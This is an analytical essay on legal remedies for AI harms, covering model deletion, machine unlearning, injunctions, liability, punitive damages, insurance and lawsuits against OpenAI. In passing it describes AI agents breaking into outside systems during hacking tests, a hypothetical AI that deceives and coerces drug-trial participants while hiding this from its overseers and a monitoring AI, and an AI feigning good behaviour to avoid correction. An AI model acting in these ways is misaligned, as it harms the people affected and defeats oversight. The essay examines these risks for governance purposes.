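Developers can also withdraw a model quickly if it runs only on servers they control. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users too much. A court could order a similar withdrawal, which would stop new conversations with the model but could not take back advice users had already followed or harmful instructions they had saved.

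### What deletion would mean for a frontier model

Suppose the FTC found that a developer had trained its leading model on unlawfully collected medical records, and ordered it to delete the model on the terms it set for Everalbum. The developer could easily erase the main files, but it would also have to find the backups, the copies at cloud companies that sell access to the model, and the earlier versions saved during training. An order usually also covers anyone who works with the company and has been told of the order, so the cloud companies would probably have to cooperate.

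Fine-tuned versions, made by giving the original model some further training, would also have to be deleted, because the words "in whole or in part" plainly cover them. This could hurt innocent customers who had built products on those versions.

The same words are much harder to apply to the developer's next model. Laboratories use existing models to write practice problems, grade answers and produce code for their successors. Read literally, the words cover a successor that learned from the old model's answers, because it was developed partly with the medical records, and they cover the model after that for the same reason. A narrower reading would let the developer delete the old model but keep most of what it gained from the records in the successor. Unless the order specified which reading applied, the developer could object, as LabMD did, that it could not tell what the order required.

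Other companies may also have trained on the model's answers, a practice called distillation, but they would not be parties to the case. The FTC could bring separate cases against them only if they had broken the law themselves, and many would be abroad. In Tran's example, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. An order against the American developer would not reach that firm, even though it has a complete copy of the weights.

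Nobody can recall a model's weights after a theft or public release. A court could order the developer to take down the download page, which would slow the spread a little. Hosting companies might remove other copies if asked, but the people most likely to keep a copy would be those who wanted it for uses the companies prohibit.

A court would also want strong reasons before ordering a frontier model deleted. In 2021 a commentator on LexBlog argued that large companies could absorb the loss of a model or two and rebuild them within days or weeks. A frontier model now takes months and enormous sums to train, and businesses depend on it, so deleting it would severely punish the developer and seriously disrupt users. The usual justification for disgorgement, that it takes away what a company gained by breaking the law, might not apply in a safety case, because a model trained entirely on lawful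 data can be just as dangerous.

### Removing knowledge from a model

An order could be less drastic if developers could remove the unlawful data, or a dangerous skill, from a model without changing the rest. Researchers call this machine unlearning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes unlearning as a possible way to deal with problematic data that a developer failed to exclude before training.

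A developer can certainly remove the influence of offending data by discarding the model and training a new one without it. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) treats retraining as the standard that other methods try to imitate, and explains that it becomes infeasible as models and datasets grow. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) quotes 2020 draft guidance from the ICO, which warned that erasing a person's data might require retraining the model or deleting it altogether.

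The cheaper methods adjust the finished model, typically by training it a little further so that it does worse on the unwanted material and keeps its performance on everything else. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey from July, reports that this often leaves the forgetting incomplete, can damage knowledge the developer wants to keep, and is difficult to verify. An engineer can't simply erase a fact, because each one is spread over many of the same numbers that encode other things.

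In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights. They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retaught them some of the facts, and asked about the others. The facts were unrelated, so learning some should not have helped with the rest. The models still regained about 88% of their original accuracy on the facts they had not been retaught, which shows that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

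*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites that result as evidence that leading methods fail to remove knowledge. It adds that even fine-tuning on a harmless, unrelated task can bring the knowledge back. Any user with modest skills may therefore be able to reverse the removal in a model with open weights, perhaps by accident.

Removing a capability is harder than removing a document. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that a model can produce material that was not in its training data by combining other things it learned. If a developer deletes every paper on a pathogen, a strong model may work out much of their content from general biology. Deleting the general biology as well would ruin the model for medicine.

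Some approaches look more promising, but a developer has to adopt them before training. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests drawing on a design called SISA, which divides the training data into separate portions and trains a separate component on each. If someone's data must be removed, the developer retrains only the component that saw it, which is about a tenth of the work if there are ten equal portions. But each component learns from less data, which tends to make the whole system weaker. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of a model's data before training it. The resulting model resisted attempts to teach it the material for far longer than models that had gone through unlearning after training. The models were small, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

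It is also hard to verify that a model has unlearned something. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), a paper on auditing companies' compliance with unlearning duties, cites earlier research that found the existing checks fragile. An assessor who asks a model about a pathogen and gets no answer learns only that the model won't answer that question. To find out whether the knowledge is gone, the assessor would have to try hard to recover it, as Deeb and Roger did, and a failed attempt might only mean that the assessor used the wrong method.

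The FTC could therefore order a developer to stop a hosted model from answering certain questions, and an assessor could test compliance reasonably well. The developer controls who can fine-tune such a model and can add filters that block bad answers. If the FTC instead ordered the developer to remove the knowledge itself, the developer could not yet do so reliably without retraining the model.

### Stopping a company that is about to break the law

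*AMG Capital* ended refunds under Section 13(b) but left injunctions available, including those against a company that "is about to violate" the law. Enforcers can therefore act before a violation occurs, and in principle they could stop a developer from taking an irreversible step.

A judge can act very fast. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026) reports that the FTC sued Credit Glory, a credit repair company, on August 3, 2026, and obtained a temporary restraining order and an asset freeze the next day. A restraining order lasts a short time. A preliminary injunction, which needs a fuller hearing, can last until the case ends, which may take years. The same newsletter reports that two companies the FTC sued in early 2024, a car dealership and a bill payment service, settled only in August 2026.

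The one-day figure leaves out the investigation, which has to produce enough evidence to convince a judge. It also comes from a case about conduct that was already happening, with customers who could describe it. For conduct that hasn't started, the FTC must show that the company is about to act, using evidence such as a release date or an internal email. It must also show that the act would be illegal, which in an unfairness case means that substantial injury is likely. The judge then weighs the public interest against the harm to the company.

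The appeals court in the Shire ViroPharma case read "about to" to mean that a violation must be imminent. The company had stopped the disputed conduct about five years before the FTC sued, and the court found that arguing the company might do something similar again was not enough.

In merger cases, the FTC regularly uses its power to ask judges to block a deal before the companies complete it. The required notice and waiting period give the agency time to prepare. It gets no such notice before a laboratory releases a model or starts a risky test.

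The FTC has also used injunctions where people's health was at stake. In April 2020 it went to court to stop Whole Leaf Organics from advertising a supplement as a way to prevent or treat COVID-19. The owner agreed to stop making the claims while the case continued. The danger was physical, since customers who trusted the supplement might have skipped real precautions, but the legal violation was false advertising, which had already begun.

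The FTC's best-known unfairness case about a dangerous machine moved much more slowly. Fuel could spray from the tanks of some International Harvester tractors, and it had burned several people, at least one fatally. In 1984 the commissioners ruled that the company had acted unfairly by failing to warn owners properly, but they issued no order because the company had sent out warnings by then. The FTC seems never to have obtained an injunction against a new technology because it was about to cause its first physical injury.

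In some cases, the FTC could still get a court order in time. Suppose an engineer emails the agency on Friday with proof that a laboratory will restart hacking tests on Monday with an open internet connection. The agency could cite the break-ins of 2026 and Anthropic's simulations of them. Its request would be narrow, because the laboratory could go ahead as soon as it closed the connection. A judge might well grant the order over the weekend.

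Now suppose the email concerns the planned release of a model's weights, and the laboratory's own staff put the chance of a mass-casualty attack at 1%. The possible harm is far worse, but a 1% chance would not meet the stricter reading of "likely", and the company would call in experts who put the chance lower. A judge would also know that a wrongful injunction could make the company lose its lead over competitors, and that Section 13(b) lets the FTC obtain one without posting a bond to cover such losses. The judge would probably refuse, and once the weights were released, an injunction could do little to prevent the harm.

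The table matches the main types of AI harm to the best remedy now available, whoever has to seek it.

| Harm | Best available remedy | What stays unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost to false claims about an AI product | Refund, usually through a settlement | Lost time, and whatever the seller can't pay |
| Break-in at an outside company | Damages from a private lawsuit, and an order to isolate tests | Secrets that have spread |
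| Personal data used in training without permission | Deletion of the data and the model, or retraining | Unknown copies, and models that others derived from it |
| False accusation by an AI system | Ban on the system, and damages if the victim sues | The humiliation, or time spent in custody |
| Dangerous capability in a hosted model | Order to block the answers or withdraw the model | Anything users have already learned or made |
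| Dangerous capability in published or stolen weights | Injunction or better security before the weights get out | Nearly everything, once copies are in private hands |
| Death | Injunction beforehand, if the danger is specific and imminent. Damages for relatives afterwards | The life |
| Lasting loss of human control over AI | Injunction beforehand, if a judge accepts the evidence | Possibly everything, including the courts' ability to enforce an order |

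## Whether damages and liability deter a catastrophe

When no court can undo a harm, liability is mainly useful for its effect on what a company does beforehand.

### What a safeguard is worth to a developer

In the basic economic model, a firm compares the cost of a safeguard with the payments it expects to avoid. Suppose a $2 million filter cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million judgment from 5% to 1%. The firm's expected payments fall from $5 million to $1 million, so it buys the filter. If the filter cost $6 million, the firm would rightly refuse, because the filter would prevent only $4 million in expected harm. A firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes therefore has reason to make the choice that is best for everyone, without an official telling it which filter to buy.

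Liability deters too little when the harm is larger than the firm can pay for. Suppose a $300 million safeguard cuts the yearly risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. It prevents an expected $1 billion of harm, more than three times its cost. But a developer with only $100 billion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected payments by only $100 million, from $200 million to $100 million. The developer declines to buy the safeguard because it costs more than it saves the firm.

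The firm buys a safeguard of cost *c* only if *c* < (*p₀* − *p₁*) × min(*H*, *A*), where *p₀* is the risk without the safeguard, *p₁* is the risk with it, *H* is the harm and *A* is the most the firm can lose. Once *H* is larger than *A*, the firm loses no more from a catastrophe ten times worse.

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it causes and liability therefore does not fully deter it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard, analyzed the problem in a 1986 article. Judgment-proof firms take too little care, do too much of the risky activity, and have too little reason to insure themselves.

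A developer has more to lose than money, because its staff would also die if AI caused human extinction. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan put a version of this point to Weil, a law professor at Touro University, who replied that the company would still bear only a tiny part of the loss. Weil imagined a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected loss to the world is $80 billion. The company goes ahead anyway, because it expects to gain $50 billion and would bear little of that loss itself.

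### Negligence or strict liability

A developer is liable for negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it would be liable for the harm it caused even if it had taken reasonable care. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges are reluctant to add to the list.

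In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that frontier AI should be subject to strict liability. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so a victim suing for negligence may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury. Courts in negligence cases also tend to ask narrow questions, such as whether a driver was speeding, rather than whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. Weil adds that negligence law rewards developers only for adopting established precautions, whereas strict liability also gives them a reason to invent new ones.

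*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Ramakrishnan, argues that this underrates negligence law. Courts have accepted that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take, so they could also find that a developer should not have released a model at all. He found no case in which a developer claimed in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers had instead argued that they took reasonable precautions. To help victims who can't find an expert witness, he would let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide.

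Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability ignores benefits to outsiders. If a developer publishes a model that is good at finding security flaws, criminals may use it for some attacks while defenders use it to stop many more. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the attacks and gets no credit for the attacks prevented. Weil would subsidize the benefits separately, which is sensible in principle but requires the government to identify them.

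A judgment-proof developer may take more care under negligence law than under strict liability, because taking the right precautions can free it from liability altogether. In the $1 trillion example, the safeguard saves a strictly liable developer $100 million in expected payments. Under negligence law, it would save the developer the full $200 million if a court found the precaution sufficient. The developer would therefore buy a $150 million safeguard only under negligence law, and would refuse the $300 million safeguard under either rule.

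One of Ramakrishnan's own examples has the same limit. A developer worth $5 billion faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in damage, and a comprehensive safety program would cost $200 million. Negligence law gives the developer an incentive to adopt the program, but the developer's expected loss is at most $100 million (2% of its $5 billion), so it would still refuse.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

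Nobody can collect the full damages after a catastrophe, so Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting them earlier. Under strict liability, a developer would compensate the victims of any smaller accident. If the accident showed that it could easily have been much worse, the jury would add punitive damages, beyond the victims' own losses, to charge the developer for the catastrophe it had risked.

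Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1-in-100,000 risk of a $10 trillion harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million. Suppose also that the model has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a related accident small enough to compensate. To make the developer face the full expected cost when it decides whether to release the model, damages in the smaller accident must be $10 billion, because a 1% chance of paying $10 billion is an expected payment of $100 million. The developer would still probably never pay anything.

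The same method would get the developer in the earlier example to buy its $300 million safeguard. If the developer has a 10% chance each year of causing a related accident, and the expected harm from a catastrophe is $2 billion a year without the safeguard and $1 billion with it, the punitive damages for an accident would be $20 billion without the safeguard and $10 billion with it. The developer can afford either amount. It would buy the safeguard because doing so would reduce its expected payments by about $1 billion a year, which is more than the safeguard costs.

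Not every accident says much about catastrophe. An AI agent that deceives the people supervising it is more worrying than one that gives bad tax advice, even if both cost their victims the same. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for a plaintiff's punitive damages:

*S* = *N* × (*C_P* / *C_T*) × (*E_P* / *E_A*)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. *C_P* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C_T* is all the compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. *E_P* measures how far precautions against the kind of injury the plaintiff suffered would also reduce the catastrophe risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophe risk, *E_P* is 1, and if they reduce the catastrophe risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. *E_A* is the average of this measure over all the compensable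 harms. A developer therefore gains little by preventing minor accidents in ways that leave the catastrophe risk unchanged.

Weil illustrates the idea with an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers, including another AI that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages.

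However, the example doesn't account for the chance that the developer would face a lawsuit like this one. An award of $2 billion covers the risk only if the lawsuit was certain. If the chance was one in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion, which is what the formula gives when *C_T* is the harm expected beforehand.

### Proving the cause and estimating the risk

A victim has to show that the developer's system caused the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. Several companies may also have been involved in the system, such as one that trained the model, one that adapted it and one that sold it. Weil would let victims sue all of them, and in many states a victim can collect full damages from one company and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

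Cause is easier to prove when a model acts on its own and leaves records, as Claude did in the 2026 break-ins, than when a criminal misuses a model. Courts often excuse a manufacturer if the misuse was unforeseeable, and some have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse. AI developers would find it hard to call misuse unforeseeable because they have warned about it themselves.

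Weil concedes that liability doesn't cover some indirect harms. If Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI then rushes out a dangerous product to stay ahead, no court will hold Meta liable for the resulting harm.

The jury must also estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate whether the system is capable of each one and how likely it would be to do it. The total would be a minimum estimate of the risk, because nobody can list every way. The jury should judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at the time of release.

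Experts disagree enormously about these probabilities. If one expert in the $10 trillion example puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000, the correct award is $10 billion by the first estimate and $1 trillion by the second. Weil answers that regulators have to estimate the same risks, at least implicitly, and have to do so before any accident has revealed how the system fails. That is a good reply to the claim that regulation avoids the problem, but a regulator can require an inexpensive precaution, such as checking an internet connection, without knowing which estimate is right.

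In the interview with Filan, Weil also argued that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are not biased in one direction. That holds only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but nine juries in ten would award nothing and the tenth would award $100 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer worth $30 billion can pay no more than that, so it expects to pay only $3 billion on average.

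### What judges would allow

Under current law, a plaintiff can usually get punitive damages only by proving malice or recklessness. Weil would drop this requirement because he thinks the purpose of punitive damages is to make up for cases where ordinary compensation deters too little. Decades ago, Shavell and another economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, made the related argument that damages should be higher where a wrongdoer was likely to escape a lawsuit. Courts didn't adopt it, and Weil doesn't expect them to adopt his proposal either. He puts more hope in legislatures.

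Even if a state legislature removed the recklessness requirement, constitutional limits on punitive damages would still apply. In 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The drug trial award would be 200 times the compensation. In 2007 the court added that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, who would include most of the people hurt by a catastrophe.

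In one helpful precedent, from 1993, the court upheld punitive damages of $10 million in a dispute over oil and gas rights where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. So judges may consider harm that was risked but did not happen. The ruling still falls far short of supporting billions of dollars in damages for a catastrophe that would mostly have harmed people other than the plaintiff. Weil suggests that a clear statute would at least give companies fair notice, which is one of the court's concerns.

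### Awards too large to collect

The award may still be more than the developer can pay, which is the problem the proposal is meant to solve. The correct award is the expected harm from the catastrophe divided by the chance of a warning accident. In Weil's bet, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction was valued at $80 billion in expected harm. If the chance of a related accident were 1 in 100, the award would have to be $8 trillion, which no company could pay. Weil's method therefore works better for moderate risks that are likely to produce a smaller accident first than for large risks that come without warning.

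Impending bankruptcy may also make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a company that has caused an enormous harm and is awaiting judgment. With little left to lose, it may rush out a more powerful and profitable model in the hope of earning enough to survive. The same could happen after one of Weil's awards, and the gamble might cause the catastrophe the award was supposed to prevent.

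### No warning, or a warning nobody reports

Weil admits that the scheme works badly if developers don't expect warning accidents. Expecting an accident is enough to change a developer's behavior, even if none happens. But thieves could copy a model's weights without hurting anyone until they used them. A capable AI system that wanted to avoid correction might also behave well until it could do serious damage. Weil replies that many systems would fail earlier, for example because they cared only about a narrow task and didn't mind being caught. That is plausible for some systems, but nobody knows how common they will be. Weil suggests other policies for dangers unlikely to give a warning.

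Developers can also keep quiet about near misses. Ramakrishnan argues that liability of any kind discourages companies from looking for dangers, because a plaintiff's lawyer can use the findings to show that the company knew about them. The law would then interfere with the most urgent task in AI governance, finding out what the risks are. If incidents like the 2026 break-ins could each cost a company billions of dollars, it might decide not to search its records for them.

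Under Polinsky and Shavell's approach, if only one incident in ten comes to light, the award should be ten times the harm. That would make the average payment per incident equal to the harm, but it would also increase the reward for hiding an incident.

Some of Ramakrishnan's suggestions address concealment. A legislature could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to look for an incident, report it, or hire credible outside investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had refused to hire such investigators could owe damages personally. This would reward candor, though a company might still bet that nobody would find out. Ramakrishnan doubts such changes would be enough. In 2024 he argued that building on tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but he now thinks developers also need duties that apply before any harm, because dangerous capabilities have begun to appear.

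### Insurance and the nuclear industry's cap

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could not deploy a model if it found no affordable policy and its investors would not put up the money instead. This would help when executives don't believe in the danger, since the insurer would lose money if they were wrong. An insurer can also demand precautions. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with spreading multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

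But an insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy's limit. Weil puts the largest existing policies at around $10 billion. An insurer that covered $10 billion of a $1 trillion catastrophe would gain only $10 million a year from the $300 million safeguard, so it wouldn't insist on the safeguard. Compulsory insurance is more useful for a developer with very few assets, which might otherwise pay almost nothing. But it couldn't cover punitive damages in some states, including California, which don't allow companies to insure against them.

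Insurers are also retreating from AI coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages from corporate policies. Several start-ups, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Armilla AI, are trying to fill the gap, and Tran notes that large insurers are testing policies for losses from chatbots' false statements. Insurers can learn to price these small, frequent losses, but they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

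Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that owes its victims nothing has nothing to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group that insurance without liability would probably not work. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability would make people pay twice for cover, once through their own health insurance and again through higher prices for AI products. That is a serious cost for everyday injuries, but it matters less for a catastrophe that would overwhelm health insurers too.

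The Price-Anderson Act has capped the American nuclear industry's liability since 1957. Each large power plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide more. Victims can count on a large fund without bankrupting anyone, and every operator has a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country.

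The cap, though, weakens deterrence in the same way a small balance sheet does, by limiting how much a company can lose. With $16 billion at stake instead of $100 billion, the safeguard in the running example would be worth $16 million a year to the company. This is tolerable under Price-Anderson because federal regulators inspect nuclear plants closely. Weil rejects the model for AI on the grounds that engineers know how to run a reactor safely, whereas nobody could write a set of rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI safe. Tran asks why taxpayers should back private AI companies if their products don't clearly serve the public the way vaccines and energy do. A cap makes most sense for AI as a way to compensate victims, with other measures used for prevention.

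### The lawsuits against OpenAI

No court has applied anything like Weil's proposal to an AI company. The current cases mostly concern chatbots, and they rest on ordinary consumer protection and injury law.

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in 2026 in the first state case against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida then sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

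On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. Each filed in its own state's courts, but they coordinated the suits and share the same lawyers. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

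The suits come closest to catastrophic risk where they discuss AI agents. They cite the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Fifteen states had already written to OpenAI about the incident in August, in a letter led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They complained that the company had not confirmed that its isolated test environment was actually isolated, and demanded that it stop such tests until it could show that it could run them safely. Idaho's complaint, quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Under consumer law, the court can penalize misleading statements and order changes, but it has no obvious way to put a price on a collapse that hasn't happened.

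OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident.

State suits can produce large payments. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. A company would spend a lot to avoid a payment that large. But the states could point to many children already using the products, and Meta could afford to pay.

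Private plaintiffs are also suing. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, squeezing months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health. If the allegation is true, the lawsuit has uncovered a decision that regulators would want to know about. California courts have combined many of the cases against OpenAI. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more cases on October 14, a day after other lawyers filed a proposed class action over children's data.

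In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed in a case against Character Technologies over another teenager's death. Some of those claims treated the chatbot app as a product. The parties later agreed to settle. Settlements pay families sooner, but they leave other developers without a ruling on what care the law requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a final judgment can take years or even decades.

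The threat of liability may already be changing products. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations, though Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of them didn't work as intended. By then OpenAI faced the Raine case, other private suits and a suit by Florida. Nobody outside the company can say how much the lawsuits influenced the release, but the new protections are what the model predicts for harms that victims can prove and a company can pay for.

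### Bills in America and a new directive in Europe

California has moved away from liability. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain harms from their models. A year later he signed S.B. 53, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that S.B. 53 limits financial penalties to $1 million. A penalty of that size would hardly affect a developer's decision about whether to spend $300 million on a safeguard.

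Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. A few months earlier, Senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits over tools that doctors and other professionals use, if the developers published certain information about the tools. Some Republicans also wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) had warned that the moratorium would replace emerging forms of accountability with a regulatory vacuum.

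In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a developer's carelessness had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision.

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury, or damage to private property or data. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult for a victim to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical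 defective items at €70 million or more, but the new one does not.

Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defense for some products. Where the defense remains, a developer might not have to pay for a failure that nobody knew how to predict.

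## The economic argument for acting before an irreversible step

Damages are a weak deterrent to catastrophe, but that alone doesn't justify regulation, because regulators make mistakes too. Economists have compared damages with regulation since the 1980s. In separate work, they have asked when it is worthwhile to delay an irreversible step.

### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits after an accident with direct regulation of safety. It identifies four factors that determine which works better: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm can pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

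People usually know more than a regulator about the risks they create, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. Someone who cuts down a tree in the backyard knows much more than any agency about the chance of hitting the neighbor's garage. A regulator who can't tell safe cases from dangerous ones has to set one standard for everybody, which demands too much care from some people and too little from others. AI developers likewise know more than any agency about how they trained a model and what it did in tests.

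But developers' informational advantage is smaller than it looks. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), points out that some dangers are common knowledge, such as speeding in a school zone, and that an authority may understand certain technical risks better than firms do. An open internet connection during a hacking test is about as obvious a danger. Government scientists with access to secret research on biological weapons may be better than a software company at judging whether a model's answers would help someone build one. And since only a few companies build frontier models, a regulator could study each of them instead of setting one standard for thousands of firms.

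Developers' ability to pay damages favors liability for everyday harms, but no developer could pay in full for a catastrophe, which favors regulation. Regulation also has the advantage when whoever caused a harm might escape a lawsuit because the harm is hard to trace, spread thinly over many people or slow to appear. Shavell's example is a lung cancer that might come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. Similarly, someone who runs downloaded model weights at home may leave no records that a victim could find.

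The effects of the two weaknesses multiply. The $300 million safeguard in the earlier example prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year but saves a developer worth $100 billion only $100 million. If victims have a 50% chance of winning a lawsuit, the saving falls to $50 million.

Liability costs less to administer than inspection, because courts spend nothing on accidents that don't happen, while inspectors have to check firms that would never have hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) adds that courts can therefore examine a firm's behavior in more detail than inspectors can. But this advantage matters less when there are few firms and the possible harm is enormous. If an inspectorate costs $200 million a year and gets one developer to buy the $300 million safeguard, society still has a net gain of $500 million.

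For a chatbot's bad tax advice, the four factors mostly favor liability. For a catastrophe, inability to pay outweighs liability's advantages. Shavell likewise concluded that society should directly constrain activities that pose major hazards to health or the environment. Shavell also thought that the law, very roughly, divided activities sensibly between the two approaches, with courts handling falling trees and regulators handling explosives and drugs. The American approach to frontier AI doesn't fit that pattern.

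A tax on risk could also work for firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. In an example from Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a firm with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage. It couldn't pay the damages in full, but it could pay a $10,000 tax equal to the expected harm. Under the same kind of tax, the AI developer would owe $2 billion a year without its safeguard and $1 billion with it, so it would buy the safeguard. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the tax doesn't depend on a warning accident. But to set the tax, officials would have to estimate each developer's probability of causing a catastrophe. To require the safeguard, they would only have to conclude that it prevents more than $300 million of expected harm.

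### Using rules and lawsuits together

Many dangerous activities are subject to both rules and lawsuits. A drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine, and patients can still sue if the medicine hurts them.

In Shavell's model, combining regulation with lawsuits can work better than either alone because fear of a lawsuit leads the most dangerous firms to take more care than the rule requires. The regulator can then set a lower standard, which saves safer firms money. In Shavell's numerical example, each firm could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without lawsuits, the best rule would make every firm spend $86.12 on precautions. The table gives the best rule when victims can also sue.

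| What each firm can pay | Chance that victims sue | Best required spending |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 |

In the bottom row, liability is so weak that it adds nothing to the rule, even though those firms could pay for 60% of the worst accident. A $100 billion developer could pay for only 10% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Shavell's numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is a reason for the government not to set light rules for frontier AI and rely on lawsuits for the rest. That approach would suit harms that developers can pay for, but for a catastrophe, the rule should demand about as much care as it would if nobody could sue.

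Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, studied how negligence law affects firms that don't know how much care a court will consider enough. This uncertainty is a problem even for firms that can pay in full for the harm they cause. Suppose a developer's model will cause $100 million of expected harm, and a $15 million test would cut this to $80 million. The test is worth running because it prevents $20 million of expected harm. But if the developer has a 50% chance of losing in court whether or not it runs the test, the test lowers its expected liability by only $10 million, so the developer won't run it.

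The same uncertainty can also make a firm too careful. If running the test lowers the developer's chance of losing to 20%, its expected payment falls from $50 million to $16 million. The developer would then spend up to $34 million on a test that prevents only $20 million of harm.

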